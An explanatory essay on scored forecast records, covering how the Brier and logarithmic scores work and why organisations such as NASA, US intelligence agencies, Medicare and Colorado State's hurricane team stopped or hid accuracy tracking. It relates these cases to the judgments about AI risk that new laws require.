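# Why institutions abandon accuracy tracking and what that means for AI risk judgments

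## What a scored record of predictions is, and how it can lapse

A scored record is a dated list of predictions, each of which someone later compares with the outcome using a fixed rule. Weather forecasters have argued about how to keep such records since the nineteenth century, and forecasting tournaments and a few grant-makers now keep them too. Many organisations that predict risks keep no such record, including some that started one and then stopped.

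California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now push the companies that build the most capable AI systems to assess the large-scale risks of those systems. Both laws leave the method largely undefined, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Such an assessment contains one or more predictions, for example that a model will not help a novice build a weapon or that a safeguard will hold. Whether the people who make these judgments will keep records that show their mistakes depends partly on what such a record requires, because it can fail at any of its parts.

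### From question to decision

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, scores predictions about its grants. Staff who recommend a grant can fill in a table of predictions about it. Each row has an event, a probability, a date and a blank for the result. One entry gave a 20% chance that researchers would run a human challenge trial on a COVID-19 vaccine candidate by 1 July 2022. Once the organisation approves the grant, the row goes into a database. After the date passes, often when the grant comes up for renewal, the staff member marks the prediction true or false, a step called resolution. The database uses the results to chart each person's accuracy, and Open Philanthropy published the totals in 2022.

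A prediction has to be worded so that a stranger can decide whether the event happened. Another entry predicted that a grantee would play "a lead role" in securing more than 20 new cage-free commitments for hens. A stranger could count the commitments, but people could disagree about whether the grantee played a lead role in securing them.

The deadline matters as much. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field that grades its own forecasts, predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. The report graded that a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It defends strict deadlines, and rightly, because without them any forecast that has not come true could be called early. However, it attaches no probabilities to its forecasts, so its tally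 of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses cannot show whether they were overconfident.

Then someone has to judge whether the prediction came true. At Open Philanthropy the forecaster usually does this, and Prieto concedes that people may settle doubtful cases in their own favour without noticing. The State of AI Report has the same weakness, but it prints a justification beside each judgment, so readers can object.

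The last steps are publishing the record and using it. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness: whether a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, whether it matches what happens, and whether anyone makes a better decision because of it. A score measures the second. A well-chosen scoring rule also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but it can't make anyone use the result.

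### Two scoring rules and one example

The commonest rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, issuing whatever forecast would score well in place of the one they believed. His remedy was to average the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

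Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale ran to 2, and some later papers follow him.) Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only p, and the score is lowest only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives as the baseline.

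The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is zero at best and otherwise negative.

Suppose three forecasters each predict the same five events, one of which happens. The first gives every event a 10% probability, the second 20% and the third 30%. The first forecaster's squared error is 0.01 for each of the four events that don't happen and 0.81 for the one that does. These add up to 0.85, an average of 0.17. The table adds two more forecasters for comparison.

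| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Average logarithmic score (nearer zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for all five | 0.20 | minus infinity |
| 10% for all five | 0.17 | −0.545 |
| 20% for all five | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| 30% for all five | 0.17 | −0.526 |
| 60% for the event that happened, 10% for the others | 0.04 | −0.186 |

The 10% and 30% forecasters tie on the Brier score because both forecasts are ten percentage points from the observed rate of 20%. The logarithmic score penalises the 10% forecaster more. The choice of scoring rule matters a good deal for rare disasters. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 1% and another who said 0.1% receive nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

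### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given 20% should happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The forecaster who said 20% throughout is perfectly calibrated on these five events but gave no indication of which one was more likely. Only the forecaster in the bottom row shows any discrimination. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a meteorologist who predicts a 10% chance of rain every day in a region where it rains every tenth day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

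Five events are far too few to judge a forecaster by. If each event had a 10% chance of happening, exactly one of the five would happen 33% of the time. With a 20% chance the figure is 41%, and with a 30% chance it is 36%. Seeing one event in five therefore hardly favours any of these probabilities over the others. This is why Friedman and Zeckhauser tell intelligence agencies to score many estimates together, as one would judge a poker player over many hands. They offer this advice in answer to the complaint that a probability can never be wrong.

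The Brier score has separate terms for calibration and discrimination. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. That last term is the overall frequency of the events multiplied by one minus itself, which in the example is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 20% forecaster has no penalty and no credit, so the score is 0.16. The 10% and 30% forecasters each have a penalty of 0.01, so they score 0.17.

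Open Philanthropy's 743 scored predictions had an average score of 0.217, where lower is better and guessing would score 0.25. By Prieto's calculation, discrimination (which he and many statisticians call "resolution") lowered the score by 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, and miscalibration raised it by only about 0.004. The staff's confidence was roughly right overall, but they were not good at telling which grants would meet their goals, perhaps because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Events they called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of those.

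In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts, all played by language models, predicted success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the panels scored 0.129, compared with 0.217 for Open Philanthropy's staff, where lower is better. Nearly the whole gap comes from the uncertainty term, which was 0.163 for the panels and 0.25 for the staff because the benchmark questions were easier to score well on. The panels' credit for discrimination was 0.040, almost the same as the staff's.

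Forecasters learned early that a success rate has to be compared with a baseline. The meteorologist Allan Murphy recounts that in 1884 a Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental tornado programme. More than 95% of the forecasts were correct, but critics soon faulted the method because tornadoes are so rare that always answering "no tornado" would also have been right nearly every time.

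### Outcomes, estimates and scores

People who discuss risk often confuse three activities that a scored record keeps separate. Counting the hurricanes in a season measures a past outcome. Saying in December how many will form next year estimates a future one. Comparing that estimate with the eventual count scores it. An organisation can count and forecast hurricanes for decades without ever scoring its forecasts.

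The confusion is easy to make in AI because so much is measured. Incident databases and tests of whether a model can find software flaws both measure things that have already happened. A risk model turns such measurements into an estimate, such as the expected annual damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. That estimate is still unscored, however elaborate the model. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on doubted that added detail was worthwhile when the underlying data are poor, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, because none have occurred and, as Jackson and colleagues add, near misses are poorly documented.

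Forecasters can still score predictions about nearer events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and practised forecasters, and its earliest questions have now resolved, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. One aim was to see whether people who were accurate on short-term questions held particular views on long-term ones. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that someone well calibrated on a precise question about next year's benchmark may be poorly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level intelligence.

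### How a record lapses

A record can lapse in six ways: the forecasts stop, the scoring stops, the wording becomes too vague to score, the organisation withholds the results, someone alters past entries, or scoring continues but nobody acts on the scores. Only the first is sure to be visible from outside.

Scoring tends to fall behind before it stops. By March 2022, 1,345 of Open Philanthropy's predictions had come due. Staff had marked 743 true or false, set 115 aside as not assessed and left 487 overdue. Prieto gives an innocent reason for the delay: staff wait for a grant's renewal before scoring its predictions. But the missing scores are not a random sample, and nobody can say whether they would raise or lower the average. US intelligence agencies had never begun scoring when Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote. The agencies reviewed the process behind their reports and held post-mortems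 on conspicuous failures, but neither exercise yields an accuracy rate.

If a prediction describes an event too vaguely, no one can score it later. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge. A scorer can still work with a clearly described event whose probability is given in words, such as "very likely", instead of a number. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest reading each of the seven standard terms in US intelligence estimates as the midpoint of its share of the probability scale, so that "probably" becomes about 65%.

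An organisation may also keep scoring its predictions but keep the results private. The forecasters can still learn from a private record, but outsiders cannot tell whether one exists. One motive is fear of what outsiders would do with the numbers, which played a part in cases at NASA and the CIA.

Entries in a record can change without anyone having a motive to alter them. *Rewriting History*, by Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a commercial database of stock analysts' recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. From one copy to the next, between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matching entries had changed. Some recommendations had gone from "buy" to "hold", whole records had vanished or appeared, and thousands had lost the analyst's name. The vendor, Thomson Financial, called the errors inadvertent, but they were not random. Bold recommendations were more likely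 to change, and the copies from 2001 to 2005 made individual analysts' stock-picking talent look more lasting than the corrected data did. Thomson was a custodian, a body separate from the forecasters that stores their predictions and controls changes to them. It had also let brokers relabel old recommendations when the brokers changed their rating scales. Its separation from the forecasters did not protect the record, and the changes were discovered because somebody had kept the old copies.

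A lapse is hardest to detect when predictions are still scored but nobody uses the scores, because the record appears to be in order. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe intelligence analysts who advance by the number of reports they publish. Little would change if their managers received a complete set of Brier scores but kept the same promotion rule.

### When a forecast ought to end

Ending a forecast can also be the most useful result of keeping a scored record. In December 2011, hurricane researchers at Colorado State University announced that they would stop predicting the number of Atlantic storms a year ahead. Klotzbach and Gray (2011) explained in *Qualitative Discussion of Atlantic Basin Seasonal Hurricane Activity for 2012* that the December forecasts had shown no skill over 20 years, meaning no improvement on the long-run average. The correlation between forecast and observed activity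 was 0.04.

The team could not have learned from its models that its forecasts lacked skill, because all three statistical schemes it had used in turn performed well on past seasons. One scheme had a correlation of 0.79 for 1950 to 2001, years whose outcomes its designers already had when they built it. Over the next ten years, when forecasts were issued in advance, the correlation was 0.13. The team could discover this drop only by keeping dated predictions and comparing them with what happened. A forecast without skill harms people who rely on it, because they mistake it for knowledge when the historical average would serve them just as well.

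One objection to dropping such forecasts is that an organisation can improve its overall score by discontinuing whatever it does badly. Colorado State limited this problem by leaving the old forecasts and their verifications online, continuing the June and August forecasts that had shown skill, and promising to bring the December numbers back if the prospects for skill improved. It replaced the December numbers with probabilities for four broad scenarios. The numbers have not returned. The December outlook by Klotzbach, Bell and Jones (2020) was still qualitative, and in 2026 Colorado State University described its April forecast as the earliest it issues. The scoring has continued, and Klotzbach, Bell and Silvers published a verification of the forecasts for the 2025 season.

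Britain's Met Office dropped its public seasonal forecasts in 2010. It had forecast a "barbecue summer" for 2009, which turned out wet, and then a mild winter, which was among the coldest in 31 years. The Independent's *Met Office abandons long-term forecasts* treated the decision as an embarrassing climbdown. The Met Office's own statement, carried by the outdoor news site grough (2010), cited no scores. It conceded that seasonal forecasts could not be precise, but attributed the decision to customer research in which the public had asked for a monthly outlook. The summer forecast had been based on a 65% probability, according to the mathematics magazine Plus, and the winter one had allowed a one-in-seven chance of cold. If both probabilities were sound and the two seasons independent, both forecasts would miss about one time in twenty. That is a reason for suspicion, but two seasons are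 too few to show whether the forecasts deserved to be dropped.

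## Records dropped because outsiders could use them against the organisation

Colorado State University left its failed hurricane forecasts online when it stopped making them, so anyone can check its stated reason for stopping. Organisations that abandon a record seldom make their reasons so easy to check. According to later accounts of four American cases, from spaceflight, intelligence and medicine, people feared how Congress, the press or the public would use the findings. Each case also has a more innocent explanation, often that the data were poor.

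None of the four cases involved a full scored record. NASA had a risk estimate, the intelligence agencies had inquiries into their own failures, and the two medical cases were comparisons between hospitals. But critics could quote the findings in all four, as they could with a scored record.

### NASA's odds for Apollo

Early in the Apollo programme, NASA engineers tried to calculate the chance that a crew would reach the Moon and come home alive. Such calculations start from a rule usually credited to the rocket engineer Robert Lusser. If a machine works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, you find its reliability by multiplying together the reliabilities of all its parts. The answer depends heavily on the figures for the parts. A machine with 3,000 parts works only 5% of the time if each part is 99.9% reliable, but 74% of the time if each is 99.99% reliable. *Reliability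 and Failure in NASA Missions*, by the NASA engineer Harry Jones (2015), recounts that Lusser announced, based on his own calculations, that the Moon plans would fail, and went back to Germany.

NASA reportedly arrived at a figure below 5%. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021), NASA's administrator then feared that the figures could do "irreparable harm" and ended numerical risk assessment to avoid alarming the public. Jones presents this as fact, but his only source is a magazine article by Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, published some twenty years after the events. The article relies on interviews and gives no references.

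NASA's own publications tell the story more cautiously. The 2002 edition of its guide to probabilistic risk assessment introduced it with "Legend has it" and gave no figure. The second edition, in 2011, told it as history but called the Apollo values "suspect". Both editions say that NASA was discouraged by its results, and neither mentions fear of the public. Boyer (2018), in slides on NASA's use of risk assessment, wrote that the estimated risk was "believed to be too high", and Pate-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in a history of risk analysis for the Shuttle, also blamed overly pessimistic estimates. Jones himself had given that reason in 2015, writing that conservative failure rates for components had produced an incorrect result.

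One other hint of concealment comes from *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, in the newsletter 1517. It quotes John Young, who commanded a Moon landing in 1972, on a formal analysis that put the chance of survival on future missions as low as 20%. "George Low never let anybody see those numbers," Young says of NASA's deputy head. The quotation is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, however, somebody at NASA was still calculating the odds late in the programme, and the agency hid the numbers without ending the analysis. NASA's *Apollo Program Reliability and Quality Assurance Status Report*, a quarterly from the 1960s, also shows that the agency kept tracking reliability against goals for mission success and crew safety. It seems safe to believe that an early estimate was very low and that NASA lost faith in such estimates. The claim that an administrator suppressed them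 for fear of the public rests on one article.

Apollo's success then seemed to prove the estimate wrong, but the accounts don't make clear what the 5% referred to. NASA attempted seven landings, and *Managing the Moon Program*, a NASA history, counts six successes. If each attempt had had a 5% chance, six or more successes would have had about a one-in-ten-million chance. If the 5% was instead the chance that the programme would ever succeed, then a single 5% event happened, which is expected one time in twenty. The estimate may also have been fair for an early design that NASA later changed, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967.

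Nobody scored this prediction. If NASA had kept the calculation and compared it with the flights, it could have learned which component failure rates were too pessimistic. According to Jones, the head of Apollo reliability and safety concluded more broadly that "statistics don't count for anything."

### The Shuttle inherits the habit

NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. The method finds weak points but gives no overall probability. NASA did commission some numerical studies of the Space Shuttle, because it planned to launch a probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, again following Bell and Esch, the first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA then decided to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force observed that the study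 had gathered failure data and disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". An internal NASA analysis estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of the kind of booster failure that destroyed the Shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven in January 1986.

The physicist Richard Feynman examined estimates of the chance of a fatal shuttle failure in an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned and that, for a vehicle with people aboard, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. He suggested that the managers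 may have given their figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed it.

Drawing on 30 years of flights, NASA later estimated that the risk on the first nine Shuttle flights had been about 1 in 9 per flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mostly after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia had exposed the main dangers, and ended almost ten times lower.

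The retrospective figure of 1 in 9 per flight deserves some of the doubt that people applied to the Apollo figure. If it were right, the Shuttle would have had only about a 6% chance of surviving its first 24 flights, as it did. A first loss on the 25th flight is about equally probable at a risk of 1 in 9 or at the engineers' 1 in 100, and several hundred times more probable at either than at the managers' 1 in 100,000. The flights are therefore enough to show that the managers were badly wrong, but not enough to choose between the other two estimates. In total, the Shuttle lost two of its 135 flights.

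Jones argues that the Apollo decision was the fundamental cause of the Shuttle disasters, because designers who never calculated the risk gave the Shuttle no launch escape system and put the crew beside the boosters. The lack of risk figures may well have made those choices easier. But the Shuttle was also politically unpopular and short of money, as Jones says. When a study did produce an alarming figure, NASA replaced it with a more reassuring one, so it could have continued its risk analysis and still built the same vehicle.

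### The intelligence post-mortems

US intelligence agencies came closer than NASA to comparing their judgments with events. Between December 1973 and September 1975, a small office called the Product Review Division produced seven post-mortems. It was part of the staff that coordinated the agencies, separate from the offices that collected and wrote intelligence. The fullest account is Richard Shryock's *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*. Shryock bore "a large responsibility" for the programme, so his history is also a defence of it, and he wrote largely from memory and press reports.

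The investigators tried to read everything the agencies had published on a subject, along with most of the raw reporting, and to interview both the analysts and the officials who used their work. They did not name individuals. Their first report covered the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The agencies had collected plenty of evidence that an attack was coming but had predicted, almost without qualification, that there would be no war. The investigators judged the analysts' main conclusions "starkly" wrong. The analysts had reasoned that the Arab states would lose, and that their leaders were rational and so would not start a war they would lose. Earlier false alarms had also made the analysts less responsive to new warnings.

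Other post-mortems found different faults. According to a formal estimate, India could explode a nuclear device at almost any time, but collectors and analysts then seemed to lose interest, and the test of May 1974 surprised them. Before the Greek-sponsored coup in Cyprus that July, analysts first warned of trouble and then played down the danger. When Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship Mayaguez in 1975, the president heard about two and a half hours after the first alert reached Washington's operations centres.

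Henry Kissinger called the first report "outstanding", and even the agencies' governing board praised its candour. The Cyprus report met more resistance. One official said it contained several factual errors, and Shryock concedes that he was partly right. A senior intelligence officer protested that nobody should expect analysts to predict a coup. Shryock replied that the report had instead faulted them for implying in July that a coup was unlikely, after they had rightly warned in June. Others complained that the investigators had the benefit of hindsight. Shryock found this an odd objection to a post-mortem, but it has some force against a programme that mostly examined failures. Only one of the office's papers dealt with a success, so the series could not yield an accuracy rate.

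The programme ended in the autumn of 1975. Shryock gives several internal causes: its own shortcomings, the departure of its main sponsors, bureaucratic politics and reorganisations, and a growing feeling among officers that candid reviews were unbalanced or mere self-flagellation. He doubts that these would have ended it without two outside forces. The first was the public reaction to abuses by the CIA and its sister agencies, and the second was the House Select Committee on Intelligence (the Pike Committee), which in his view exploited that reaction. Under threat of subpoena, the agencies gave the committee post-mortems, which it used against them. The committee then fought the president over publishing classified material from the report on the 1973 war, before giving way.

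Shryock helped run the programme, so he had reason to put most of the blame on outsiders. The timing doesn't settle whether he was right, because President Ford dismissed William Colby, the director of central intelligence, that same autumn. Shryock also mentions, almost in passing, that the programme's own top managers had not always fully supported it. Outside scrutiny helped to end the programme, but for a time it also gave Colby a reason to continue it. He asked for the full Mayaguez post-mortem in August 1975 partly to show Congress and the White House that the agencies could examine themselves candidly, and perhaps to head off the committee's criticism.

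Some of its reforms survived. A new kind of urgent warning paper, the Alert Memorandum, was already reaching senior officials, and in 1976 the agencies finally agreed to issue a single situation report during a crisis instead of several competing ones. But the reviews became weaker. When the agencies assessed their performance on Cuba's intervention in Angola, the officers responsible examined their own work, and Shryock thought the result failed any test of objectivity. He advised that a revived programme should send reports outside the agencies only with the director's approval. That would protect the reports from hostile readers but also let a director withhold the most embarrassing ones.

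### Medicare's hospital death rates

In 1986 the agency that ran Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began to publish each hospital's death rate among Medicare patients beside the rate that a statistical model predicted from information in the hospital's bills, such as patients' ages and diagnoses. Outsiders could easily use the results. *1993 Index Hospital Quality* (1993), from the research organisation NORC, required publicly available data sets for its measures and gave these mortality rates as an example.

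Hospitals objected that the model could not account for how ill their patients had been on arrival. The most extreme case on the first list was a hospice, where most patients had come to die. In 1993 Bruce Vladeck, the agency's new head, stopped publication. His stated reason was that the adjustment for patients' condition was inadequate and unfair to inner-city public hospitals.

A made-up example shows why that criticism was sound. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients with the same diagnosis and give equally good care. At both, 5% of the mild cases and 25% of the severe cases die. The first hospital has 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, so 9 patients die. The second has 40 mild cases and 60 severe ones, so 17 die. If the bills record only the diagnosis, the model predicts 13 deaths at each. The first hospital looks better than expected and the second looks worse, even though their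 care is equally good.

A hospital with 100 patients and 13 expected deaths could easily have anywhere from 7 to 19 by chance alone. Adding more diagnoses to the model helps only up to a point, because a bill may not show whether a patient arrived with pneumonia or caught it on the ward, and adjusting for complications the hospital caused hides poor care.

These are reasons to improve a measure or attach warnings to it, but they don't by themselves justify ending publication. New York State, which publishes death rates after heart surgery, took the more expensive course of collecting clinical information about each patient. Medicare published no comparable national figures until 2007, when it released death rates for heart attack and heart failure. Vladeck's explanation fits the known flaws well enough to account for the decision without assuming fear of embarrassment. Still, the hospitals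 that pressed the criticism had something to lose from publication, and even a valid objection served their interests.

### Codman's results and the 1919 hospital survey

The Boston surgeon Ernest Codman tried to measure hospitals by their results long before Medicare existed. His "end result" idea was to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment worked and, if it did not, to find out why. In 1912, according to the American College of Surgeons, he told American surgeons that hospitals needed adequate records to study end results and so measure their own efficiency. He then tracked end results at his own small private hospital and published the cases. Historians count 123 errors in his records of 337 patients.

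Few colleagues followed Codman. In *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (1918), he complained that it was "idle" to standardise hospitals without considering the standard of what each one produced. He had already lost his Harvard post after unveiling a cartoon in 1915 that mocked Boston's medical establishment for putting its fees before the truth about its results.

The American College of Surgeons, a professional body founded in 1913, took up hospital standards. It inspected how hospitals were run and what records they kept, but did not examine what happened to their patients. Its first large survey covered 692 hospitals with at least 100 beds, and only 89, or 13%, met its minimum standard. According to a much-repeated story, College leaders burned the list of hospitals in the furnace of New York's Waldorf-Astoria hotel in October 1919 to keep it from the press.

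The figures are not in doubt, because the American College of Surgeons repeated them in a 1931 address. It said that 89 of 692 hospitals had met the standard, and called this "astounding" given how simple the standard was. If the fire took place, it destroyed the names of the 603 hospitals that had failed, so patients could not find out whether their own hospital was one of them. The College lost much less, since it could still use the totals to argue for reform.

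After the survey, the College formally adopted its minimum standard on 20 December 1919, about two months after the supposed fire, and went on inspecting hospitals until a joint commission took over in the early 1950s. Hospitals had let the inspectors in voluntarily, and many would surely have refused a second visit if the first had put them in the newspapers. Hiding the names may have kept the inspections going, but the continuing inspections checked how hospitals were organised and left Codman's question about results largely unanswered.

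### How blame moves the threshold for a warning

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, describes a pressure that could make such retreats routine, which it calls "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it issues warnings more readily. When some of those warnings prove false, other critics attack it for crying wolf, and it becomes more cautious until it misses another threat. The paper's recent examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which critics said the agencies had failed to connect the dots, and the search for Iraq's non-existent weapons of mass destruction, after which critics said they had connected too many.

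The argument comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they give a warning. Tetlock and Mellers use the example of an analyst judging which authoritarian governments are unstable. Unstable governments tend to show more signs of trouble than stable ones, but the two groups overlap, so some stable governments look unstable and some unstable ones look stable. The analyst warns whenever the signs of trouble pass a chosen threshold. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the analyst makes but does not reduce the overlap.

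Suppose there are 100 stable and 100 unstable governments, each with a score for signs of trouble. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the average unstable government scores one standard deviation higher than the average stable one.

| Analyst | Unstable governments correctly flagged | Stable governments wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle threshold | 69 | 31 | 62 |
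| Lower threshold, after blame for a miss | 84 | 50 | 66 |
| Higher threshold, after blame for a false alarm | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Better evidence: the averages are two standard deviations apart | 84 | 16 | 32 |

The second analyst catches 15 more unstable governments than the first but raises 19 more false alarms. After the next scandal, the third analyst raises fewer false alarms but misses half of the unstable governments. Only the last analyst has improved, and blame would not produce that improvement unless it led someone to find better evidence or methods.

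Shifting the threshold for a warning can still be the right response. If a country decides that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, its agencies ought to warn more readily, even if they make more mistakes in total. Tetlock and Mellers accept that this is a question of values and want elected politicians to settle it openly. They object when an agency moves its threshold after each scandal and presents the move as better analysis. Without a record of many stated probabilities and their outcomes, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's analysis has improved or only its threshold has moved.

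The same pressure gives an agency a reason not to create such a record. As Tetlock and Mellers put it, the agency does better to "reduce than to increase the targets for the second-guessers". People who know how an event turned out tend to exaggerate how foreseeable it was, and they judge a decision by its result. An agency that expects this treatment can expect to lose more from a clear, dated prediction that failed than to gain from many that came true. Some politicians may also like things as they are, since they can use intelligence while in power and attack it while out of power.

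This theory has little direct evidence behind it. Tetlock and Mellers draw on a large body of psychological experiments, but they call nearly all the accuracy curves in their diagram "purely speculative". Nobody could show that blame had left the agencies' accuracy unchanged, because it had never been measured.

### How well the theory fits the four cases

The post-mortems fit best, and they contain something like a swing in the threshold for warning. Earlier false alarms had made analysts sceptical, and they missed the war of October 1973. In February 1975, at one member's urging, the agencies' governing board changed a new estimate on the same region at the last minute to warn that the Arab states might attack Israel within days. The warning proved false, and the sixth post-mortem examined how the mistake happened. Two episodes are too few to establish a cycle, though, and in the Cyprus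 crisis between them, analysts who had recently suffered for missing a war still played down a coup.

If Shryock is right about the committee, the programme's end also fits this pattern. The post-mortems gave critics better evidence against the agencies than critics could have found themselves, and the agencies stopped writing them. An internal prediction market that US intelligence agencies ran decades later lapsed for more mundane reasons, so such records can also end without pressure from hostile outsiders.

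NASA only partly fits this pattern. An estimate that looked far too gloomy after Apollo may have worked like a false alarm, making the agency too slow to believe the next one. But blame did not alternate. If Bell and Esch are right, the administrator acted on criticism he only expected, and most of the other accounts say only that the numbers were bad. The history of nuclear power also suggests that hostile scrutiny does not always drive organisations away from numbers. According to NASA's guide, the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment "almost as a last resort in defense of its very existence". It needed to convince people who already thought its reactors dangerous, and a calculation might help. Apollo, by Jones's account, already had strong support in Congress and a very large budget, so NASA had little to gain from an alarming number.

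The theory explains the two medical cases least well. Medicare and the College of Surgeons were measuring hospitals' performance rather than their own, so the hospitals bore the embarrassment. Medicare's figures had faults serious enough to justify at least a pause, whatever the hospitals' motives for pointing them out. The College hid the names but kept the totals, the standard and the inspections, so it retreated much less than NASA or the intelligence agencies did.

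## Forecasting systems that lapsed for lack of demand or an owner

Accuracy tracking can also end without any damaging disclosure. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange where staff bet on world events. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Its funding expired in 2020, and no agency would run it permanently.

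A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon sells for 60 cents, the traders together put the chance of a test at about 60%. The agencies' market ran on a classified network, and staff traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Each contract eventually paid out or did not, so trading also produced a record of forecasts scored against outcomes.

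The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had tried something similar in 2003 with the Policy Analysis Market. Unlike the later market, which lasted ten years, it ended in a public row. DARPA shut it down within the year because people objected to betting on national security (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*).

### A market with traders but no owner

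*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how neither of two organisations took lasting responsibility for the prediction market. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which helped found the market, develops new methods and expects others to put them to use. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint estimates, took charge of the market for a time and then gave it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and the money later ran out.

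Hardly anyone who wrote intelligence reports had used the market's results. One interviewee thought that 10 to 20 finished reports had cited the market while it ran, which is at most one report per 9,500 forecasts.

From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also paid for a forecasting tournament, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. Research teams competed to get the best results from prediction polls, in which people state a probability directly instead of trading. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It trained forecasters to start from base rates and avoid common biases, put them in groups, and gave extra weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters. Ciocca and colleagues write that the project beat the classified market by 25 to 30%, though their source for that margin is an interview with Tetlock. The agencies gave analysts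 the project's training course, but nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put poll results into a finished report.

Many such projects were short-lived. Ciocca and colleagues list 14 American forecasting programmes since 1994, of which 11 had closed by 2021, not counting the prediction market, for which they give no closing date. Some were research projects that had finished. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues wrote earlier, in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (2021), that nearly all the programmes launched between 2008 and 2018 ended under President Trump. But the later list shows that four of them had closed by the end of 2016, so the change of government is at most part of the explanation.

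### What 25 insiders said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. They sorted the answers under five explanations they had chosen beforehand, and one person's answer could count towards several.

| Explanation | Interviewees who cited it | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | No office was responsible, and analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts |
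| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers could not act on numerical probabilities |
| Doubts about efficacy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and readers did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time to try a new system |
| Opacity | 2 (8%) | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

"Bureaucratic politics" covers several complaints. Some interviewees meant only that no one was responsible for the market. Others thought it threatened people because it gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. One speculated that middle managers would dislike it because "it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate." The share who blamed fear of being scored was therefore probably much smaller than the 60% in this category.

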